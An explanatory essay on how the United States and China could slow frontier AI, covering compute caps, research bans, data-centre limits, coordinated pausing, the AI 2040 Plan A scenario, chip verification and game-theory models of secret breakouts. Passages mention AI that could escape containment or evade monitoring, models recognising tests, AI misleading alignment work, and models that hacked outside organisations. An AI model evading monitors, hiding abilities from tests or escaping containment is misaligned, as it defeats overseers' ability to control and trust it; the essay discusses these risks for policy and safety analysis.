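Scher and colleagues could have relied on lowering the cap. Under their draft, the head of a joint technical body could change it at once for thirty days, after which the United States or China could veto the change. But a cap that kept falling would eventually reach the level of ordinary computers, and inspectors cannot visit every home. The draft therefore also bans or controls the research that makes a compute cap obsolete. It covers five kinds of work:

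- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the compute it needs
- ways to spread training over many small sites, or to evade the thresholds
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on medical diagnosis, new drugs, materials, climate and robots for particular tasks would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general. A joint office would decide which research is banned and which may continue under supervision, and would revise those decisions as the field changed.

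If the ban held, the cap could stay at the same level for much longer. The ban would also guard against a breakthrough that needed little compute, which no limit on chips could stop. But ideas are harder to supervise than chips, which are physical objects. One reader of the announcement of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the slowdown plan that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, described how supervision of algorithms might fail. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model smoother to use. Some academics sense that the model has also become smarter, but the standard tests do not show it. By the time American and Indian regulators have discussed it, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over what looks like a small improvement to a chatbot. The reader thought such supervision could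 not slow progress by more than a factor of two, and would rather have governments control chips and chip factories.

An agreement that restricts AI research would also limit free speech. In the same discussion, a reader called for tight restrictions on publishing and sharing AI research. The reply was that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and to tell whether the companies' safety claims were true. Scher and colleagues don't like restricting research either, but they argue that a limit on compute alone would still let AI improve through better algorithms.

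Their draft would also control training but let people run existing models, because the models in use when they wrote it did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They added that an AI able to automate much of AI research would require controls on how people ran it as well. The case for leaving use uncontrolled has since weakened. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that AI was already writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although it had not fully automated their research. If existing models can find better algorithms, an agreement that did not restrict their use would allow some of the work that the research ban is meant to stop.

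### A cap on new data centres

A much simpler agreement would limit how many gigawatts of additional data centres each country could build. Albert Wenger proposed this in a 2026 Continuations blog post, *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*. He argued that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding massive capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. Other countries could join, and might be allowed to build more than the United States and China to serve their own people.

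Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and projects about 370 gigawatts by 2031. If all construction stopped at the 2026 level, capacity in 2031 would be less than a tenth of the forecast.

The effect on the largest training runs might come late, however. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts in June 2030 if past trends continued. That is less than a third of the capacity that already existed at the start of 2026. No single site has 9 gigawatts, but developers could link several sites and take chips away from other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total. The rest went to uses such as cloud services and the systems that recommend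 videos and posts. Under a power cap, a frontier developer might outbid these users, so the cap could at first make cloud computing more expensive without making training runs any smaller.

Wenger expects ordinary users to lose little from a slowdown. He thinks businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can already do, so a slowdown would give them time to catch up. He may be right about the models' abilities, but businesses that want to use today's models more widely would still need data centres to run them. Unless governments limited chips too, a cap in gigawatts would let companies replace old chips with ones that do more work with the same electricity.

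Despite these faults, the proposal would let two presidents agree on a number of gigawatts at a summit without first settling what a frontier model is or how to measure FLOP. The limit would be weak in its early years and strong later, so it makes more sense as a first step than as the whole agreement.

### Why a capability ceiling is hard to apply in advance

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring what governments fear. Better algorithms do not weaken a limit based on these tests, because the limit applies however a model became dangerous. But developers can test a model's abilities only after training it, so a model that breaks the limit already exists by the time anyone can detect it. Somebody could steal its weights, or its maker could use it internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the models that hacked outside organisations in July 2026.

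Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a way to act on such tests. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and wrote for companies, but the two governments could adapt the idea. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside testers, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to create biological weapons.
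2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

During the pause, the developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. In the weakest version of the scheme, only public pressure would make them comply. In stronger ones, they would sign an agreement, share an auditor who could tell all of them about a failure, or face a legal duty to pause.

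OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after the hacking incidents, but no rule required other developers to pause too, which would have made the restraint mutual.

Alaga and Schuett left open the hardest choice, which is how badly a model must fail before everyone stops. A low threshold will let false alarms halt the whole industry, while a high one may let a dangerous model pass. They also did not define which models count as "similar", which would matter a great deal between rivals. Suppose an American model failed a test for cyberattack skills. China's leading developer would have to stop too, although its own model might have passed, and Beijing might suspect that Washington had arranged for the model to fail in order to stop a competitor from catching up. Developers would also have a reason not to search very hard for abilities that would force them to stop.

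In a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That shows broad support for the principle, but negotiators would still have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough to require a pause.

Two methods can narrow the gap between training and testing. Testers can examine a model at intervals during training, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the joint body do this and order a halt. A developer can also train smaller versions first and look for warning signs. Neither method is certain, because abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow. A capability ceiling therefore needs a second limit that applies before training starts, such as a maximum increase in compute from one model to the next. This would limit how far a new model could overshoot the ceiling, and test results would determine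 whether the developer could make another increase.

### A limit on the pace

Limiting the size of each step and how soon the next may follow would limit the pace of advance. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had suggested a yearly limit on capability growth, without saying how to measure it.

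Better measures now exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the capability of different models on a common scale, so that it can express progress in units per year. Another measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* breaks the growth of this horizon into two parts. If Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, then

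d log Y/dt = ε (d log C/dt + d log A/dt),

where ε measures how strongly the horizon responds to extra compute.

The formula shows how much a freeze on compute would achieve by itself. Europe 2031 puts the current growth of the world's AI compute at about 2.2 times a year. If training compute grows at that rate and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, algorithms account for about 61 per cent of total progress (the logarithms are 0.79 for compute and 1.25 for algorithms). If the two governments froze compute completely, progress would therefore continue at 61 per cent of its former speed. The slowdown would probably be larger, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms, but capping compute would still fall far short of capping the pace of progress.

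A limit on the pace gives people time to study each generation of models before the next arrives, but it doesn't set a point at which to stop. If the danger begins at some particular level of ability, slow progress will still reach it.

### Plan A: rise, pause, restart

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan, combines a limit on the pace of AI development with a ceiling. It presents the project's recommendations as a year-by-year scenario that assumes an unusually wise American government. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement, though Kokotajlo himself expects it sooner.

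According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the countries first declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training while they negotiate, after which growth in AI capability resumes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains that from the early 2030s the United States and China raise a shared capability ceiling together, at the same rate. Existing companies still train the models, but in monitored data centres, and everyone in the world can use the models.

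*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, describes a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities around 2035, once it matches top human experts at almost all tasks. People then use these systems for several years to work on making more powerful AI safe. Around 2040, once governments are confident that their AI systems are aligned, they hand those systems some of their ultimate powers, such as control of nuclear weapons. Development towards superintelligence restarts soon afterwards. Alexander writes that the 2040 date suits the story, and that the world should wait until 2100 if the systems advise it.

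Plan A's pause would still leave people free to use AI enough to transform their lives, so most would not experience it as a pause. In a summary for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, Rodriguez and Cox report that by 2032–33 the economy in the scenario is growing by about 85 per cent a year. Countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for compute. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs, and a public dividend supports the rest.

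### A wide margin or a narrow one

Scher and colleagues would stop AI development well below the level they fear, whereas Plan A would let it come close to that level and then pause. Their cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level that Epoch AI expected about ten models to pass by 2026. If research continued at the central estimate of its past rate, it would be about 56 months before a training run at the cap could match what a 10²⁶ FLOP run could do at the start. The research ban is meant to lengthen that period. With a margin this wide, an error of a few months in anyone's estimate would matter little.

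Plan A leaves no such margin. It sets its ceiling at the point where, by its own estimate, people can still contain an AI that turns out to be misaligned. The systems would run in data centres with connections so slow that smuggling out their weights would take decades, and other AI systems would monitor everything they did. Alexander accepts that these measures would fail against a true superintelligence. If tests understated a model's abilities, or if a somewhat less capable model could escape, the world would already be past the safe point. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts the plan.

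Systems at the level of top experts could also do AI research, so a ban on training larger models would not be enough. Plan A has to govern how people use its most capable models as well.

One reason for letting AI become this capable is that a system as able as the best human researchers might make alignment research much faster and also cure diseases. Another is doubt that any agreement can last for many decades, which is why *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes using the time productively. It also describes a full shutdown, called Plan S, as an alternative, and says that this might even turn out better than Plan A.

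Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues also work, prefers the shutdown. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Soares predicts that people using AI to help with alignment would probably converge on wrong answers and proceed anyway. He doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown.

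The underlying disagreement is about whether expert-level AI would help people solve alignment or mislead them. Nobody can test that before building such AI, so a wide margin is safer while an agreement holds. That margin is also more demanding, since companies would have to stop building models as large as some they already sell.

### Holding back chips or holding back algorithms

Plan A's ceiling rises mainly because the two countries build more data centres, while they hold back better algorithms. Companies may study new methods but must publish them, and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, objects that if the agreement collapsed, this approach would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, much faster. Under the plan, software progress stops in about 2030, but the world's compute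 grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the plan, so one that would have taken a year could take two weeks. In 2040, it would be about 600 times faster and could take a day. The unused algorithms would add to the danger, because a country that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once.

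Davidson suggests the reverse, which is to stop building data centres and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. Less computing power would then accumulate. But more compute may be a safer route to the same ability, because developers can build large models that reason in readable text, while getting that ability from fewer chips might require models that reason in a form people can't read. Better algorithms also leak more easily than chips do, so they could help secret projects.

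He is unsure which is safer overall, but leans towards limiting hardware first because that choice is easier to undo. If governments later decided they needed more compute, they could build it, whereas few would agree to demolish data centres worth trillions of dollars. This is a good argument for starting with chips, but if algorithms kept improving at their past rate, a fixed stock of chips would still become 7 to 12 times as useful in two years. A hardware freeze would slow AI only if governments also slowed research, or if researchers turned out to need many more chips to keep making progress.

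## How each side could check the other

To trust a limit on training, each government would need to know how many advanced chips its rival has, where they are, what they are used for and what the rival's researchers are working on. Inspectors could watch every chip in a hundred data centres and still learn little about whether the rival was complying if nobody knew how many chips it had elsewhere.

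| What each side must know | Checks usable now | Checks that need development |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Sales records, declarations, inspectors in chip factories | A complete record of each chip from factory to data centre |
| Where they are | Site visits, satellite images of large sites, electricity records | Remote location checks, reliable ways to find small sites |
| What they are doing | Inspectors on site, cameras, power measurements, switching chips off | Devices that confirm what a chip did without revealing the data |
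| What researchers are doing | Interviews, whistleblower schemes, ordinary intelligence work | Automated review of code and of the work that AI models do |

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, three companies make nearly all the specialised memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on this small number of suppliers. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

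Plan A would also put American and Chinese auditors in the chip factories. Alexander calls control of the chip supply "easy" in Astral Codex Ten, since all the important factories are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. The politics may be harder, because the most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

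Chips already sold are harder to count. Inspectors could draw up a balance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips counted at declared sites.

Public information already shows which companies own most of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to their owners, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace all but about a million of the rest. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

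Governments can demand sales records, which should help them find chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too big to hide, and the chip companies' customer records would lead to the others. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo similarly said that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could require their owners to declare. Both figures come from the people who designed the plan, and nobody has tried such a search. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team disagreed about covert projects and still has "substantial uncertainty". If the 98.5 per cent estimate is right, about 300,000 chips would remain unfound, based on Epoch AI's count.

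Scher and colleagues' draft would also require each country to hand over a register of the chips in its larger clusters by the 120-day deadline. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where possible. Each country would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

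### Finding the data centres

Each side would want to check the other's register, and the simplest way is to visit the sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible checks, rates physical inspection as deployable now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* agrees, if the host lets the inspectors in. But inspection takes a lot of labour, and occasional visits cannot show what happens between them. The survey reports that the most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. It would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

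The number of large sites seems small enough to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. That estimate is probably too low, and it predates much of the building boom. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Satellite images can reveal others without the host's permission, mainly by showing cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A site with about 10,000 H100s draws around 10 megawatts and is usually detectable this way. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records can also reveal a large load that stays constant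 day and night, but only if the power companies share them.

Finding undeclared sites is therefore the weakest part of the system. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first check to fail as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model. Inspectors can still count chips in factories and supervise them in declared data centres, because they already know where to look.

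Location checks could help with chips that inspectors know about but cannot visit often. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as non-invasive, and as new but possible with existing technology. It also discusses video inspections, which are relatively well established, and asking an owner at short notice to return a particular chip.

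The paper suggests that enforcing export controls would be a good trial for a wider agreement. But it would test only half of such an agreement, because American export checks cover chips that have left the United States. China would also need to check the chips that stayed in the United States.

Scher and colleagues would let a country request a challenge inspection of a suspected site if it has credible evidence. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But every member of the Executive Council would first have to consent, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper, since a host has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no country has ever requested one.

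### Seeing what the chips do

Scher and colleagues' draft and Plan A both let companies keep running models, so inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists how compute is divided between training and running models among the things that governments can check now or soon.

Inspectors could detect training by measuring the data traffic between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Alternatively, inspectors could require connections that are fast enough for running models but too slow for training them. Scher and colleagues add tamper-proof cameras, power and heat measurements, and permanent on-site inspectors. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and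 inspectors would check that they stayed off.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing the number of operations used in training, or the share of computing spent on it, does little to show whether a developer is complying with more detailed rules. To check that, inspectors would need records of the work itself.

Inspectors could use such records by having the operator declare what each chip did, then rerunning a random sample of that work to see whether the results match. The sample can be tiny. Suppose inspectors can check each minute of each chip's work separately, and they rerun one minute in a million. A day of forbidden training on 10,000 chips would produce 14.4 million falsely declared minutes. Inspectors would rerun about 14 of them on average, and the chance of picking none would be less than one in a million. The method works only at declared sites, and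 only if the software gives the same result each time it repeats a task.

Estimates of when the equipment could be ready vary. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations working on it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to five years for monitoring built into chips that could resist a capable state, and say they have seen little progress since.

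These forecasts cover different equipment. Adding devices around existing chips should be quicker than designing new chips, and the *Plan A* team says in its list of further work that parts of the retrofit are already in progress. Until the equipment is ready, inspectors would have to be on site.

The cost looks small compared with the industry's spending. Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion site, that is $10 million to $100 million. The estimate excludes what a company would lose if inspectors made it switch off its chips.

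Checking what people do with a finished model is much harder. Scher and colleagues write that inspectors can more easily tell whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. AI companies already scan conversations for some dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons, but a rival government would also want proof that the scan covered everything.

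### Checking what researchers do

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the draft agreement's lead author, examines how governments could check compliance with the draft's research ban. One difficulty is that testing a better algorithm may need little equipment. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

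Some features of AI research make the inspectors' job easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to detect. Relatively few people have the necessary skills; a reasonable estimate is tens of thousands. If governments banned the research, most of them would probably stop. Scher guesses that the total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

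The paper assesses 28 measures, which range from interviews to software that reads a company's code and reports only possible breaches. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of declared chips and three at the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Five of the 28 prevent or discourage breaches rather than detect them.

Whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start soon. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective means of finding secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would void contracts that stop employees from reporting breaches, and would have countries offer asylum to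 whistleblowers and their families. The offer of asylum may matter most, because an engineer on a secret state project in either country could face prosecution for spying and would have little reason to trust a promise of protection from the government running it.

American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers, and the researcher's own government could oversee the interview. At declared organisations, full-time auditors could watch the work, as US inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher prefers automated review for these organisations, which could protect trade secrets by calling in a person only when something looked wrong. But inspectors would need proof that the software had reviewed all the code and that nobody had fooled it.

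Inspectors could also look for the results of forbidden research. If they reviewed every large training run for methods that nobody had published or declared, a secret group could not use its discoveries on the biggest computers without revealing them to the inspectors. Inspectors could also test models and investigate any that had improved more than the permitted methods could explain, though the tests alone could not prove a breach.

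As AI takes over more research, the few human experts will matter less, and a secret project would need only chips and a capable model. But inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could monitor people, and doing so would not raise the same legal and moral objections.

Scher is uncertain how easy it would be to verify a research ban. The paper ranks the 28 measures only informally and reports no trials of them, so the evidence that a ban could be verified is weaker than the evidence for a limit on large data centres. The paper also warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

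### What inspection gives away

A government that means to comply may still refuse to let inspectors in. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to convince its rival that the state is complying, but revealing too much can make the state less secure, for instance by showing the rival what to attack. They found this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War.

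A simple model shows how the problem can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Let openness run from 0 (the rival sees nothing) to 1 (it sees everything). Suppose the United States needs openness of at least *a* to believe that China is complying, and China can safely allow at most *s*. An agreement is possible only if *s* is at least as large as *a*, and the same must hold when China inspects the United States. If *a* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.5, no inspection scheme will satisfy both governments, even if both intend to comply.

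Some weapons were easier to check than others. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in SALT I to freeze the number of their strategic missile launchers. Satellites could count the launchers, so each side could check the other without sending anyone into its territory.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. Chips in the same building may run a shop's chatbot and process intelligence for the armed forces. An inspector who checks them for forbidden training could learn how much computing power the military uses and when, and might see customers' data or a company's best algorithms. Even the register of chips is sensitive, because it could serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues regard this partly as an advantage, since a country whose chips are in known places has more to fear if it breaks the agreement, but a general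 might see it as a reason not to sign. The register would reveal least about the largest sites, which rivals can already see from space.

Weapons are even more sensitive. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to checking compliance with detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in fields such as weapons. These obstacles would make the November understanding on military AI difficult to verify, because inspectors would have to examine how each side's forces make decisions.

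### Checking without seeing everything

Better technology could help by letting inspectors learn more from outside or by making inspections reveal less. Arms control has long used the second approach. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed at the gates of certain former missile factories. They could weigh large vehicles that left and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory, so they learned little beyond whether a banned missile was leaving.

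*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much compute a developer used, or which training techniques, without exposing private data. Outside auditors could also test a model without direct access to its weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that data centre operators could add to existing hardware, in principle using parts already on sale. It would disclose only what the parties had agreed in advance, and confidential data would never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form. The system depends on strong physical security. It is still a design, and its developers want critics to look for flaws in it on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

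China would not trust an American device to report on American chips, and the United States would not want a Chinese device that could send its secrets to Beijing. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the two sides do not need hardware that both trust. China could supply the computer that reruns a sample of an American company's work, and the Americans could control the room and every connection out of it. China would trust the result because it had built the computer, and the Americans would rely on their control of the room to protect their secrets. Chinese data centres would have the same arrangement with the roles reversed.

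The connection out of the room could be extremely slow, because the computer only has to report whether the work matched the records. At 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak. The method protects algorithms much less well. Scher points out that they are often small pieces of knowledge, and a short description of one could get through even a slow connection.

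Scher and colleagues would also allow sensitive sites, such as military data centres, to have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. This would make the agreement easier for armed forces to accept, but other parties might think it unfair, and the reduced access would apply to the sites a rival is most likely to worry about. Moving military work out of commercial data centres would let inspectors see more of the commercial ones, though the military sites would still need some checks.

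Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research, which companies would have to publish. Outsiders could see almost everything a company's researchers can, except model weights, customers' data and a little other sensitive information. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR, a US organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, explains the appeal of this openness by describing the work on METR's report on risks at AI companies. The evaluators had to decide in advance what to ask and justify each question. The companies could then redact the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

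With full openness, outside scientists could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies' researchers could spot a breach as it happened. The evaluator accepts that this openness would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China, and expects governments to settle for something more limited. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, full openness would give each side all the assurance it needed about research, but would probably expose the leader more than it would accept.

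### How complete the picture has to be

The number of chips needed to reach a compute cap within a given time rises in proportion to the cap. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which by their figures 32 H100s could reach in about a year.

| Cap on a training run | H100s that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 |

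Satellite images reveal most sites with more than about 10,000 H100s, so they could be used for much of the checking under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the level in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Checking Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require accounting for nearly every cluster of a few dozen chips, and they admit that finding clusters this small would be challenging. Plan A's 98.5 per cent would not be enough by itself for such a low cap, since the missing chips could still form thousands of clusters of that size. The two governments would also have to account for more of the chips over time if they lowered the cap as algorithms improved.

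A low cap also makes inspections more likely to affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that several critics called even Plan A's chip controls a "global panopticon", though Plan A would not need to cover devices in people's homes. The complaint would be stronger if dangerous training became possible on ordinary computers.

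Inspectors need much less detail to check a limit on new data-centre capacity. If each country may add a fixed number of gigawatts, they have to find the large sites and estimate their power use, but they do not need to know what the chips are doing. Missing a few small sites would hardly change the total.

To check a capability ceiling, each side needs a complete list of the other's most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally, and enough access to test them. The list must be complete because any missing model could be the one that exceeds the ceiling. Even a complete list would leave some doubt, because testers cannot yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and models are getting better at recognising tests. To check a limit on the pace of progress, each side needs the same access repeatedly, with tests that are comparable across generations of models.

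A research ban would require each side to know more about the other's work than any other limit would, because a few people with a small cluster may be enough to make an important discovery. None of the available measures can provide that much information. Each side can accept more gaps in what it knows if a hidden project would take longer to turn its discoveries into a lead.

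## How a secret breach is deterred, and how long a pause can last

A hidden project is dangerous if it can grow into a lead before the other side stops it. The response window is the time a compliant country has to detect a breakout and answer it before losing its position. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated this window for a pause between a leading country and a follower. Gan found that the window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, and that after a certain date neither would want to pay for the inspections needed to deter the other.

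### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

The follower in Gan's model advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between the two each month, so the follower learns quickly when it is far behind and slowly when it is almost level.

Suppose the leader is 29.4 units of capability ahead, and the follower gains 4.9 units a month, 1 from its own research and 3.9 from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to draw level, rather than the six it would take at that speed, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Halfway there, diffusion brings only 1.95 units a month, and near the end the follower gains little more than 1 unit a month in total.

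If *a* is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and G the gap when the leader halts, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and used them to calculate how much the follower must depend on the leader. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves and compute grows, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share for China, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed lag. In the simpler version above, a 12-month catch-up implies a share of 94 per cent if the lag is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight.

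A leader can lengthen the time its rival needs to catch up. In the full model, halving diffusion increases that time from 12 months to 14.9, and better security at AI companies is one way to reduce diffusion. Slowing the rival's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, increases it from 12 months to 13.5. Gan leaves out what these measures would cost and whether they are feasible.

### What a country gains by pausing alone

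A leader could use those 12 months to pause without an agreement. Gan examined how this would affect the risk of catastrophe, again using figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The leader's own development during that period carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a follower is racing too, the chance that either country causes one is 80 per cent.

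| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of a catastrophe caused by either country |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety | 29% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% |
| Spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% |
| Limits its own risk in each month | 97% |
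| Does AI research only with models from some months earlier | 87% |

Pacing at home can therefore make the world less safe. Without a follower, the monthly risk limit would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65, and using older models would lower it to 68. But both measures slow the leader mainly towards the end of the 18 months, when AI is most capable and each extra month is most dangerous. This gives the follower, which does less safety research, time to catch up. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk limit is the best way to regulate American companies, partly because it slows them late, and would set it at a level that kept the United States ahead of China. In Gan's simulation, the risk rises even though the leader also stays ahead.

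These results assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them reaches the top level, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to make the other's safe. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it also reaches that level, the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent in a race and still 94 per cent if the leader first pauses for 12 months to work on safety. Under the monthly risk limit, the chance is then 99 per cent, no worse than in a race.

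If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk falls to 27 per cent, only slightly below the 29 per cent the leader can reach by pausing alone. But the leader cannot pause alone for longer without letting the follower overtake it, whereas a joint pause can continue. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 per cent, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3 per cent. The leader therefore gains mainly time from a joint pause, provided that neither country cheats. The benefit also depends on the assumption about when the danger ends. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent.

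### Why a one-in-three chance of detection can be enough

Gan's game about cheating has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
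|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not answer | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

The payoff from mutual restraint, for example, is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

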